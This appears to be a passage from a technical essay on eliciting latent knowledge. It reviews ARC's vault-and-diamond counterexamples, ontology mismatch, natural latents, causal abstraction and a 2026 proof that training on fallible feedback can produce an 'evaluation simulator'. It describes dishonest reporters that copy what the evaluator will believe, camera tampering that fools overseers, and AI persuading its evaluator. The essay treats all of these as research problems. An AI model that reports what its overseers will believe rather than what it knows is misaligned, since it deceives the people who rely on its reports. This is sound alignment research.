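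Turner accepts a counterexample from Evan Hubinger as decisive. The encoder could work out what several extra cameras in the vault would show and give those imaginary videos to the human's net. This would help the human's net about as much as a direct translation would, and in training the videos would accurately show what was happening in the vault. But a later attack could fool the imaginary cameras too. The predictor's state would then represent the theft, while the videos given to the human's net would still show the diamond from several angles.

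Leo Gao's objection again depends on how much computation translating and simulating require. Translating requires more as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, but simulating the human does not. An encoder could therefore simulate the human with little computation, set the variables that the reporter reads to the expected answers, and use the rest of the human's net as storage for the predictor's calculations. Even an encoder that translated might distort the information it passed on if doing so made the human's net perform more useful computation.

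The Alignment Research Center's account of the contest describes an extreme version of this problem. Suppose the predictor needs the result of some long calculation. The encoder could describe a room with a computer in the corner running that calculation, and make what happens next depend on the computer's output. To infer what happens next, the human's net has to do the calculation. If the encoder can choose any calculation and the human's net spends nearly all its time on it, this is close to the best possible use of the net, and the room the encoder describes has almost nothing to do with the vault.

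Even a successful version might weaken the predictor, because learning an easily translated representation of the world could make it worse at forecasting. Turner wasn't sure how serious this would be. The Alignment Research Center's contest page explains why such losses matter in its discussion of another proposal. If training a reporter costs about 10% as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost adds only another 10% of the predictor's cost. But if developers restrict how the predictor works, someone who doesn't may end up with a better one. Turner was excited by the idea but thought it 90% likely that no simple design of this kind avoids every counterexample.

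### Which counterexamples are least secure

None of the four penalties works in the worst case, but Christiano and colleagues think their attempts reveal important "weaknesses" in the human simulator as a counterexample. They trust some of the breaker's replies less than others, and write that the reply to penalizing computing time "offers much more hope" than those before it. That reply depends on what developers ask in training, and they can't rule out a clever set of questions that gives the translator a large enough advantage. The Alignment Research Center left the same possibility open in its contest rules. It let the breaker assume that a person questioning the reporter won't think of questions that require hard inference, but said that whoever designs the training method might still find a trick for generating them.

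The memorizing reporter has a different weakness, which is that it needs a predictor with a short description. A realistic predictor's starting probabilities can't be described briefly because they contain so much information about people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this weakness rescues the penalty, partly because a simulator also contains a lot of information about people, but they say the question "isn't completely settled". They see significant promise in the penalty when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they think is the typical case.

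One counterexample from the contest may require too much computation to work. Some contestants proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, keeping what is needed to answer questions and discarding what would reveal the video. The counterexample is that the best compression could use the human simulator, working out what a person would believe and storing only that. This takes fewer bits than an honest compression because it drops everything that means nothing to a person. But the obvious way to find the shortest code is to list every world the person considers possible. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure that a bad reporter could do this, and assuming there is an approximation that needs little computation makes this case more pessimistic than the center's earlier ones. In practice, the center expects the best compressor to translate in some places and imitate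 human inference in others.

Christiano and colleagues first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that favours the translator. By the time they published, several of their penalties did so in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure whether there was one fundamental obstacle or many technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

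## Miasma and strawberries: human concepts with no exact counterpart

A penalty on a reporter's length or running time can favour the direct translator only if a direct translator exists. A direct translator requires a translation function for every variable in the human's net, but two nets can make identical predictions even when some of those functions don't exist.

### Two switches and one coin

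Suppose a light V on the vault's wall is either on or off each morning. A guard believes that two hidden switches, D and N, control it. In the guard's model, each switch is independently up with probability one half, and the light is on when exactly one of them is up (V = D xor N). The predictor's net has no switches, only a fair coin Z, and the light is on when Z is 1.

| Switch D | Switch N | Light V | Guard's probability | Predictor's coin Z |
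|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

Equal predictions don't guarantee that one net's variables can be translated into the other's. Both nets give a 50% chance that the light will be on, and no record of the light, however long, could favour one over the other. Yet D is not a function of Z. For either value of Z, any rule that turns it into a single value for D is wrong half the time. When Z is 0, for example, the switches may be both down or both up.

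This predictor has no information about the switches beyond the light itself, so it isn't concealing anything. An honest reporter can only answer that D is up with probability 50%, and the human simulator gives the same answer. But the example shows that a predictor can forecast well and still have no combination of variables for something people ask about. Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their impossibility proof by assuming that the human and the AI share their variables.

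There can also be too many translations. Suppose the predictor has two fair coins, A and B, and the light is on when exactly one of them is 1. The guard's switch D could then correspond to A, to B, or to the opposite of either, and each option reproduces all her probabilities if N is chosen to match. *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge* (2026), which studies what agents can infer from private reports on a shared outcome, notes that several maps between a detailed and a coarse model often fit the same probabilities. Here, checking switch D on two suitable mornings would show which map is right.

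### A net without diamonds

An ontology mismatch can take several forms. Christiano and colleagues often imagine people who think in terms of solid objects and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms, or people who know the standard model of particle physics and an AI that thinks in terms of vibrating strings. They find these examples useful but don't expect such deep physical mismatches. If one did occur, it might be relatively easy to handle, because scientists could track how the new structures make up the old ones. An AI might also think at a higher level than people do. For example, it could forecast the distant future from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants.

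"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" focuses its concern on mismatches in which the predictor's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than human ones. A predictor might rely on a tangle of correlations and rules of thumb that captures real regularities but contains nothing a person would recognize as a concept. In 2021, when the report was written, researchers could identify some of the structures inside large language models but not many others. The report describes it as plausible that such models mostly use familiar concepts, but without enough knowledge to be confident either way.

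The worst case comes up in the discussion of giving people the AI's knowledge. A speculative method called imitative generalization would search possible changes to the human's net for the one that lets people, with AI assistance, make the best predictions. Ideally, the search would add an account of transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. People could then use the improved net to recognize an attack on the camera's memory and label it correctly.

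The net that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond". People who adopted it could forecast the video extremely well, but it isn't clear how they could use it to label anything except the video. The search might also keep a variable named "diamond" but change what it stands for, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

Christiano and colleagues leave open the possibility that we could still find the diamond even then. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, along with a computer that can run it. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, we could watch it produce a video of ourselves walking around, and perhaps find within a few years which parts of the simulation correspond to people and chairs. The right correspondence might seem obvious once someone found it, but Christiano and colleagues want a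 procedure for recognizing it in any net, and they don't have one.

### Questions with one right answer

Since some human concepts may have no exact counterpart, Christiano and colleagues limit the questions a reporter has to answer. Under this limit, which they call narrow elicitation, a question counts only if it already means something to the person asking and its answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. The reporter doesn't have to teach people new concepts or decide borderline cases. If something happens that people have no way of asking about, the reporter is allowed to attribute it to chance.

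They most want to know why things look normal. If people on camera appear healthy, the usual explanation is that they are healthy and the camera works. But the camera could be pointing at a moving picture, the people could be actors, or tiny computers could be controlling some of their neurons. Each of these could produce the same video only if someone took care to make it look right, since a moving picture, for example, could show almost anything. The reporter has to distinguish the usual explanation from the others, but it doesn't necessarily have to describe how the deception works.

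A chair is an easy case, even for an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields and has no variable for a persistent object. If someone asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago, the reporter should say yes, because in her model the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 because it is the same chair. If a thief swapped it for an identical chair at 7:05, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. This explanation would still be wrong if the thief had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, even though people might disagree about whether it was the same chair.

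The same reasoning applies to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose parts are replaced until none of the originals remain. A narrow reporter only has to be right about why the ship looks the same, which is that the people repairing it choose similar parts. It doesn't have to decide whether it is still the same ship.

Miasma is harder because the human theory is false. Suppose people think that bad air (miasma) causes the flu, while the AI predicts outbreaks with a model of viruses. The predictor has no variable for miasma, but the word still corresponds to something real. If ten guests fall ill after a party and people can explain such a cluster only by miasma, the reporter should say that miasma was present. If a poisoner obtained the guest list and poisoned all ten, people might again infer miasma, but the reporter should say there was none, because the poisoning matches the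 usual pattern only by coincidence.

A translation function for miasma might therefore look for an infectious virus, but its boundaries would be unclear. For example, spoiled food can make ten guests ill, and the theory of miasma may not determine whether that counts as miasma. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues would never accept a wrong answer about miasma as a convincing counterexample to a training method. They think deciding what the right answer would be is a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

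Another example is a strawberry that an AI assembles on a plate from scratch. People have no precise rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so a narrow reporter doesn't have to say whether this is really one. But people can ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. If the AI made the strawberry by a process nobody understands, the reporter may say that the atoms came together by chance, or that something beyond human understanding happened, but not that someone picked the strawberry from a plant.

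Letting the reporter attribute events to "chance" has odd results when an intervention only affects things people already treat as random. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his brain make him say 7. The reporter is allowed to call his choice random, because people had no better explanation for a 7 even without the machines. But if she asks him for the capital of France and a machine that has replaced part of his brain makes him say "Paris", the reporter is not allowed to say that he learned it at school.

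### Whether narrow answers are enough

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. It should also be clear whether people are alive and healthy in a future that is going well, so if that has become a borderline question, something has already gone wrong.

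They sketch a way to choose an AI's actions using only such answers. A person compares the versions of herself that might exist tomorrow and picks the one she would most trust to make further decisions. She might prefer one who has eaten to one who has missed a meal. That future version then chooses the same way, and after many rounds the AI takes the action it predicts the last person in the chain would like best. Nobody at the start has to understand the distant future, but small errors at each round could add up. The authors think people already run this risk when their daily choices shape who they become.

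Manipulation is a more specific problem for this plan. Suppose a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips. No single day looks wrong to her, and a narrow reporter doesn't have to warn her about an influence she couldn't recognize. Christiano and colleagues would have the AI consider the other advertisements she might have seen. She had no strong preference among them beforehand, and almost none of the others would have led her to care about paperclips, so the one unusual outcome should count for little.

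But unusual outcomes aren't always bad. If most possible mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, sanity would be the unusual outcome, and it would depend on ordinary air. The authors would therefore also favour conditions similar to those people are adapted to. They call this their current best guess, and admit that the AI might have to answer questions about what would have happened if other agents had acted differently. They don't know whether a solution to narrow elicitation would provide those answers.

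### Natural latents

Limiting the questions doesn't prove that the predictor's variables determine the answers. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee this. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have different latent variables but make the same predictions about two observations, X1 and X2. Write Λ for an agent's latent variable, which may consist of several variables taken together. Their result uses three conditions:

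- **Agreement on observables:** Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X1 and X2.
- **Mediation:** X1 and X2 are independent once Λ is known, so P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and that both of their latents satisfy mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

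A natural latent is enough because the two observations are independent once Bob's latent is known, so anything they have in common must pass through it. Alice's latent can be worked out from either observation, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use either X1 or X2 as his latent, because the two are trivially independent once either is known. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each observation must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

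The light on the vault's wall can illustrate the theorem if two cameras film it, so that X1 and X2 both equal V. The guard's latent is the pair of switches. It mediates, because the switches fix both pictures, but it isn't redundant, because neither picture reveals the switches. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the switches can be recovered from the predictor's latent, and they can't be recovered from its coin. The coin is a natural latent, since either picture reveals it and nothing else about the pictures varies. It must then be a function of the guard's latent, and it is, because Z = D xor N.

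An exact natural latent exists only when some quantity can be worked out with certainty from each observation alone, and knowing that quantity makes the observations independent. Suppose instead that the cameras are unreliable and agree on only 90% of mornings, with every combination of pictures possible. Then the only quantity that can be worked out from each picture alone is a constant. A constant can't explain why the pictures usually agree, so there is no exact natural latent.

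Approximate natural latents are more common. In a container of gas at equilibrium, every region gives almost the same temperature reading, and the details of distant regions are nearly independent once the temperature is known. The theorem also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits of remaining uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin with an unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about twice that uncertainty about the first batch's result, or 0.12 bits.

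They expect many minds to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the observations are related. A system that can pass only limited information between its parts would have a reason to compute it. This gives some reason to hope that people and an AI would share concepts such as temperature, but the argument is an intuition rather than part of the theorem.

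For the vault, the guarantee does not cover the cases where the human simulator would be wrong. If X1 and X2 are two stretches of video that people watch, they can work out a natural latent from either stretch, so the human simulator would get it right too. The approximate version allows exceptions, but it limits only the average uncertainty. In the one-camera vault, the human who has seen the video has about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about the diamond on average, yet she can still be wrong about a theft that leaves no glitch.

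The memory fault also violates agreement on observables, because the predictor and the human differ on how often the diamond will look safe. X1 and X2 could instead describe parts of the world that no camera shows, but both nets would have to contain those parts and agree about them.

### What a causal map must preserve

Other researchers compare models both by their predictions and by what happens when someone changes a variable. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines when a coarse model is an abstraction of a detailed one. In the paper's models, an equation determines each variable's value, and a context supplies the values that come from outside the model. An intervention sets a variable's value directly instead of using its equation.

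Write τ for the map from detailed states to coarse states. Every possible coarse state must be the image of some detailed state. There must also be a matching map τ_U from detailed contexts to coarse contexts, which again reaches every coarse one. For every detailed context u and every allowed intervention i,

τ(M_detailed(u, i)) = M_coarse(τ_U(u), ω(i))

Here M(u, i) is the state that results from context u after intervention i, and ω(i) is the coarse version of the intervention. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same state as translating first and then intervening in the coarse model. We cannot choose ω separately to make this work, because intervention i corresponds to a coarse intervention only if τ maps the states compatible with i onto exactly the states compatible with the coarse one.

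In one example, 99 voters see some combination of two advertisements and vote for or against a proposal. The coarse model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and keeps only the number of yes votes in each group and the winner. Choosing which advertisements to run means the same thing in both models. But making voter 3 vote yes has no counterpart in the coarse model, because it guarantees his group at least one yes vote without fixing the group's total.

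An older definition allowed ω to be chosen separately and considered only particular probabilities for the contexts. Beckers and Halpern show that even unrelated models can satisfy it. For example, a model of an election and a model of a vault might each have only one context, which is certain to occur, and allow no intervention except doing nothing. If one map sends every election state to what actually happens in the vault, and another sends every vault state to what actually happens in the election, each model counts as a transformation of the other.

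The stricter definition rules this out, and also rules out a translation from the predictor's coin to the guard's switches. The predictor's variables Z and V have only four combinations of values, while D, N and V have eight, so no map from the four can produce all eight.

Beckers and Halpern expect the most useful abstractions to be constructive. A constructive abstraction divides the detailed variables into separate groups, possibly leaving some out, and computes each coarse variable from its own group. A direct translator may not fit this definition. It might have to search the same points in space for both the diamond and the robber, so their groups would overlap. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, any abstraction that allows every coarse intervention is constructive, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that are not.

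A more serious difficulty for the direct translator is that the human's net may be wrong. In the one-camera vault, the human's net has no arrow from the vault's action to tampering. If the action changes from a harmless one to the attack on the camera's memory, with everything else fixed, the translator's answer to "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" changes from no to yes. In the human's net, changing the action can't change whether there was tampering, so the two sides of the equation can't match for both actions. Honest translation therefore fails the definition because it correctly reports an effect that the human's net leaves out. Developers could exclude the attack from the allowed interventions, but the definition would then not constrain how the map handles it.

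Requiring a map to preserve the human's dynamics can even favour a dishonest map. Christiano and colleagues make this objection to an early proposal for ontology mismatches, which was to find a map under which the two models behave alike. Suppose someone has tampered with the sensors so that a robbed vault looks safe to people. Mapping the robbed vault to "the diamond is safe" reproduces what people would expect to see next, but mapping it to "the diamond is gone and the sensors look normal" may not, if their model is wrong about tampering.

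### Searching for the map

Even where a correct map exists, someone has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents make translation possible in principle, but the agents must still work out which words refer to which latents. We can use the definition of causal abstraction to test a proposed map. Neither theory provides a training method that, given a predictor's internal state and a set of human labels, would reliably produce the direct translator.

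Researchers train maps from the internal states of neural networks to simple algorithms. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory of causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their outputs. Researchers can test a map with an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

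A trained map can pass such tests without revealing anything about how the network works. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can connect any neural network to any algorithm. The researchers also trained complicated maps to connect language models with random parameters to an algorithm for choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The maps predicted the effect of every interchange intervention tested, although the models had learned nothing.

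Allowing only linear maps avoids this result but assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as the language models were trained, so a map's complexity may partly reflect what a network has learned. They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. In the two-net model, a strict limit would also exclude the direct translator whenever an honest translation has to be complicated.

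## A weather reporter: the 2026 impossibility proof

Friedl and colleagues show that developers could end up with a dishonest AI even if the AI and the people questioning it described the world with the same variables, so that nobody needed a translation function. In their running example, an AI uses reported measurements to answer questions about sunshine, which its developers can't observe.

### Adding decisions to a Bayes net

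The 2026 proof uses a causal influence diagram to describe the situation. This is a Bayes net with two extra kinds of variable. A decision variable has no table of probabilities, because an agent chooses its value. A utility variable is a number computed from the variables that point to it, such as the agent's score in training. The remaining variables, such as the weather, are chance variables. Arrows into the decision show what the agent sees before it decides. A policy gives the agent's decision for everything it might see, and an optimal policy has the highest possible average utility.

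The arrows also stand for causes. An arrow from the sunshine to a gauge means that changing the sunshine would change the reading, but forcing the reading would not change the sunshine. An intervention, such as forcing a reading, replaces one variable's table and leaves the others unchanged. Friedl and colleagues use interventions to represent every way a new situation might differ from an old one. The training distribution is then the set of interventions available to the developers.

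They define an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every intervention, so the agent knows how its situation has changed. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that a known change is easier to handle than an unknown one. An agent therefore needs whatever it must have learned for known changes to handle unknown ones too.

A training strategy has three parts: a score that depends only on variables the developers can observe, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an untrained agent and the data into a trained one.

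### A gauge that jams

Suppose the measurements come from a sunshine gauge. As illustrative numbers, say it is sunny on 40% of days, and on 1% of days, whatever the weather, the gauge jams and reads "sunny". Otherwise it reads correctly. The AI sees the gauge reading and the output of a solar panel, which always shows whether the sun is out. The evaluator who grades the AI's answers sees only the gauge.

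| Type of day | Days in 10,000 | Gauge | Panel | Honest answer | Evaluator's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 4,000 | sunny | bright | sunny | sunny |
| Dull, gauge working | 5,940 | dull | dark | dull | dull |
| Dull, gauge jammed | 60 | sunny | dark | dull | sunny |

The evaluator is right to trust the gauge, because when it reads "sunny", the probability of sunshine is 4,000 / 4,060, or 98.5%. She is wrong only on the 60 days in the last row, and the AI can recognize all of them.

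### True answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues use two diagrams with the same variables. The true model describes how the world works, and the agent's subjective model describes how the agent believes it works. An answer is truthful if it matches the actual value of the variable in question. It is honest if it is the value the agent finds most probable. Write o for what the agent has seen, P_A for the probabilities in its subjective model, and Y for the variable. An answer d is honest if

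P_A(Y = d | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y | o) for every value y

An honest answer is therefore a best guess, and with three or more options it may well be false. If an AI gives sunshine 40%, cloud 35% and rain 25%, its honest answer is "sunny", although by its own estimate that answer is more likely wrong than right. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition partly because language models mostly make plain statements instead of reporting probabilities. The definition loses information that the direct translator kept. In the vault, plans with a 51% and a 99% chance of keeping the diamond safe would both get an honest "yes".

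They illustrate the difference between honesty and truthfulness with a football referee who relies on his linesmen when ruling on offside. In one case, the linesmen are right 99% of the time, and the referee repeats a call that happens to be wrong. He is honest but not truthful, and nobody in his position could have done better. In the other case, the linesmen are always right, but the referee believes someone has bribed them and overrules a correct call. He is honest again, but his ruling is wrong because his model of the world is mistaken.

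Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that exclude both cases. If what the agent sees always settles the answer, then in suitable environments the best guess of an agent above some level of capability is always correct, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This matters for training because developers can't read an agent's beliefs to grade its honesty, but they can sometimes grade whether its answers are true. Even below that level, an agent scored on being right does best by giving its best guess. Similarly, if an infallible video review checked every call and a referee were paid for the correct ones, he would have a reason to call what he thought he saw, even when he was wrong.

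### Why capability implies an accurate model

The proof of Theorem 4.1 relies on a result by Richens and Everitt. They measure capability by regret, the difference between the best possible average utility and the agent's own. They prove that an agent with low regret after a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximately correct causal model. As regret falls to zero, the model becomes exact.

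Their method finds the point at which the agent changes its answer. Suppose an AI scores 1 for naming tomorrow's weather correctly, and it sees nothing beforehand. We tell it that with probability q someone will clear the sky, and otherwise nothing will change. If p is the ordinary chance of sunshine, the chance is now q + (1 − q) × p, and the AI should switch from "dull" to "sunny" when this passes one half. If it switches at q = 1/6, p must be 0.4. We can recover the arrows and the rest of the tables from the agent's decisions alone by mixing interventions on other variables in the same way.

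For small regret δ, the error in each table entry is at most proportional to δ. Friedl and colleagues add up these errors over all the variables that lead to Y, and get a limit of the form

|P_A(Y = y | o) − P_true(Y = y | o)| ≤ C × δ

When the observations determine the answer, the true model gives the correct value a probability of 1. The agent's best guess is therefore correct whenever C × δ is below one half. If C were 50, a regret δ below 0.01 would be enough.

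The constant C grows with the number of variables, and also when some observations are rare. For example, the gauge reads "sunny" while the panel is dark on 0.6% of days, always in dull weather. If an AI's model included that 0.6% but also gave a 0.7% chance to the same readings occurring in sunshine, it would be wrong by less than one percentage point. But whenever the AI saw those readings, it would put the chance of sunshine at 0.7 / 1.3, or 54%, and its honest answer would be false. Developers most want to ask about unusual failures, which require the most accurate model.

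The word "suitable" also requires that the best policy depend on the environment and that the agent's decision not affect the utility by changing the environment. The second condition holds for the weather reporter but would not hold for a reporter whose answers determine which plan a vault carries out. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases, and Friedl and colleagues cite later work that partly extends it.

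The result that Friedl and colleagues borrow also applies only to variables that influence the utility, although they state it for all chance variables. Sunshine qualifies because it affects the gauge, which affects the evaluator's verdict. If she judged the weather from a calendar instead, an AI could match her verdicts without learning how sunshine works.

A more technical difficulty is that the theorem holds for "almost all" diagrams, meaning that tables filled with random numbers would have zero chance of producing an exception. But observations can settle a hidden variable with certainty only if some table entries are exactly zero, as with a panel that is never dark in sunshine, and random numbers would never produce those zeros either. Every case like the solar panel could therefore be an exception and would have to be checked. Requiring near certainty instead would avoid this difficulty,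 and honest answers would then nearly always be true.

### Copying the evaluator's mistakes

In most cases that matter, developers have only an evaluator who gives her best guess, not an infallible review. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches her verdict and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that says what the evaluator will believe. This generalizes the human simulator, because the evaluator could also be an automated test or another AI.

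She makes a learnable mistake if, given what the AI sees, her most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. On the 60 dull days when the gauge jams, the AI sees a "sunny" reading and a dark panel. It can tell that the weather is dull and that she will write "sunny". Over 10,000 days, an honest AI scores 9,940 and an evaluation simulator scores 10,000.

Theorem 5.1 generalizes this. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. An agent is robustly capable if its policy is optimal in every training situation. An honest policy is not optimal once some verdicts are predictably wrong.

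Random mistakes don't have this effect, just as the labeller's slips in the vault didn't favour the simulator. If the gauge never jammed but the evaluator wrote down the wrong verdict on a random 10% of days, telling the truth would still be the best policy.

The theorem's statement omits a condition that its proof needs. An AI could believe that the panel must be faulty whenever it disagrees with the gauge. This AI would answer "sunny" on the 60 days, score 10,000, and be honest by definition, because it says what it believes. The proof excludes such an agent using Theorem 4.1, which requires that the AI's observations determine the answer and that the AI have low regret after every intervention of a certain kind, not only in training.

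Some of the changes that Richens and Everitt consider hide inputs from the agent. An AI that always sees the gauge could match the evaluator by repeating the reading, without any beliefs about the weather. But if a change hides the reading, the AI has to work out from the panel what the gauge probably read, which requires knowing how the panel, the sunshine and the jams are related.

The theorem also assumes that the AI's answer does not influence the evaluator's verdict. If the AI could talk her into agreeing, its decision would affect its score by changing her mind, and the theorem would not cover it. An agent that persuades its evaluator is therefore a separate problem from one that predicts her.

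### Flawless feedback

Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the agent may start copying her mistakes later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI trained to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and every label is right. The AI might learn to recognize correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. These two approaches give different answers only on code with flaws too subtle for her to find, and the training data contains no such code.

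Their Lemma 1 makes this argument for goals in general. Suppose two ways of scoring an agent have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is optimal for the second score does very badly on the first. An agent that pursues the second score everywhere will look optimal throughout training. If the training strategy may output any optimal agent, it may output this one. The agent then fails in that other situation because it is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

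For honesty, the first score rewards the answer most likely to be true, and the second rewards agreement with the evaluator. Under Theorem 5.2, training may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator never errs in training but would err in some other situation, and if training is indifferent between robustly capable agents.

Suppose a technician services the gauge every morning during training, so it never jams. All 10,000 verdicts are correct, and the honest AI and the simulator both score 10,000. After training, winter ice jams the gauge every day. The honest AI still reads the panel and is always right. The simulator answers "sunny" every day and is wrong on 6,000 of 10,000 days.

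The size of the failure matters because Lemma 1 requires the second policy to do very badly on average, while the proof of Theorem 5.2 shows only that some answers would be wrong. If the technician stopped coming and the gauge went back to jamming on 1% of days, the simulator would be wrong on 60 days in 10,000, which is probably too few to count as very bad. The argument therefore requires a situation where the evaluator is often wrong, as happens once the gauge has iced up.

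The outcome in winter also depends on whether the evaluator knows about the ice. Friedl and colleagues' formula for her best guess uses the true model as it was before the change, so she still treats a "sunny" reading as 98.5% reliable and writes "sunny" every day. If the formula used the changed model, she would know that the reading meant nothing. Since the chance of sunshine is only 40%, she would write "dull" every day, and the simulator would be wrong on 4,000 days instead of 6,000. The theorem applies in both cases because she makes mistakes in both, but the simulator gives opposite answers.

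The proof also uses the unchanged model in the score meant to reward honest answers, which seems to be an oversight. Suppose that snow covers the panel, the gauge still works normally, and the AI knows this. When the AI sees a "sunny" reading and a dark panel, it should ignore the panel and answer "sunny". The score would reward "dull" instead, because before the snow that combination always meant a jammed gauge. Using the changed model in this score would fix this.

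Friedl and colleagues explain why economists' methods for making honesty the best strategy don't solve the problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to her. This works because the winner receives the object and pays for it. An AI answering questions after training may receive no reward for any answer, so training has to produce an agent that stays honest without one.

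### What indifference assumes

Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on the premise that training is indifferent. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers can tell, the algorithm might output either. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that premise, because if training may produce any agent that matches the feedback, and one of those agents is a simulator, then it may produce a simulator. The theorem gives no probability for this, so it is compatible with a method that produces an honest agent nearly every time.

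Their abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy "that depends only on agent behaviour" can produce an honest agent with certainty. But a strategy can depend only on behaviour without being indifferent. For example, an algorithm could test candidate agents from a fixed list and keep the first one that matches every verdict. It would judge each agent only by its answers, yet the order of the list would determine whether it kept the honest agent or the simulator. If the developers knew that the honest agent came first, the theorem would not apply. Ordinary training also favours some agents over others, although nobody currently knows this ordering well enough to guarantee honesty.

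The theorem therefore doesn't rule out penalties on an agent's internal computation, such as those on length and running time, since they are meant to make training prefer one agent. It also can't show whether they would work, because an agent in this formalism is only a rule from situations to policies. Two programs that always give the same answers count as the same agent, even if one takes a million times as long to run. Even when training isn't indifferent, it may prefer the wrong agent. For example, a reward for variable answers can favour the random-seed reporter that the Alignment Research Center described.

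Theorem 5.1 covers only agents with the best possible score, though it does not assume indifference. As with the wrong labels in the vault, a large enough penalty on the simulator would outweigh the 60 points that the honest AI loses. The honest AI would disagree with some verdicts, so it would not be robustly capable in the theorem's sense, but developers would presumably be glad to have it.

### A shared set of variables

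Compared with the model of Christiano and colleagues, the causal influence diagrams make it possible to define honesty without a translation function and to prove when honest answers are true. Friedl and colleagues do this by assuming that the agent's model has the same variables as the world and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. These assumptions set aside the problem of mapping between two models, which ARC had called the core difficulty. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge the gap and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in the AI's model. They also consider only questions about the value of a variable, so their definition doesn't cover a question such as whether ice causes the gauge to jam.

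The evaluator is also better informed than the human in the vault example, whose net lacked an arrow from the vault's action to tampering. In the formula for her best guess, the evaluator reasons with the true model and makes mistakes only because she sees too little or because something has changed. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption overly optimistic and suggest giving her a subjective model. She would then have a mistaken net, like the human in the vault example, but would still share all her variables with the AI.

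In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Ward, propose training an AI to approximate a Bayesian posterior instead of rewarding it for agreement. The training data would separate claims from facts. In the weather example, the data would record that the evaluator wrote "sunny", and whether it was sunny would remain a latent variable for the AI to infer. The AI would then treat her 60 wrong verdicts as evidence to explain, perhaps by a jammed gauge, instead of answers to copy.

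This only helps if the AI takes "it was sunny" to refer to the weather and not to what people would conclude about it. Bengio and colleagues say that the meaning of such a statement must come from the broad pattern of evidence. They specify what sorting claims from facts should achieve, but don't give a finished algorithm for doing it. They also argue that a dangerous predictor would be rare, because it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. But a human simulator could do that by following one simple rule, so it isn't obvious that such a predictor would be rare.

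*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) keeps the evaluator but varies how much she can see. Developers would tell a language model how good the oversight is for each part of its training, then ask it after training to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. In the gauge example, some verdicts might come from a person who sees only the reading and others from a person who also sees the panel. An AI could learn that better oversight brings verdicts closer to the truth, and answer truthfully when told that the oversight is ideal. It could also learn to imitate the best-informed person in the training data, and be wrong whenever something fooled her too. Both strategies match every verdict in training, so if training favors neither, Theorem 5.2 applies again.

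## A neural network in place of a Bayes net

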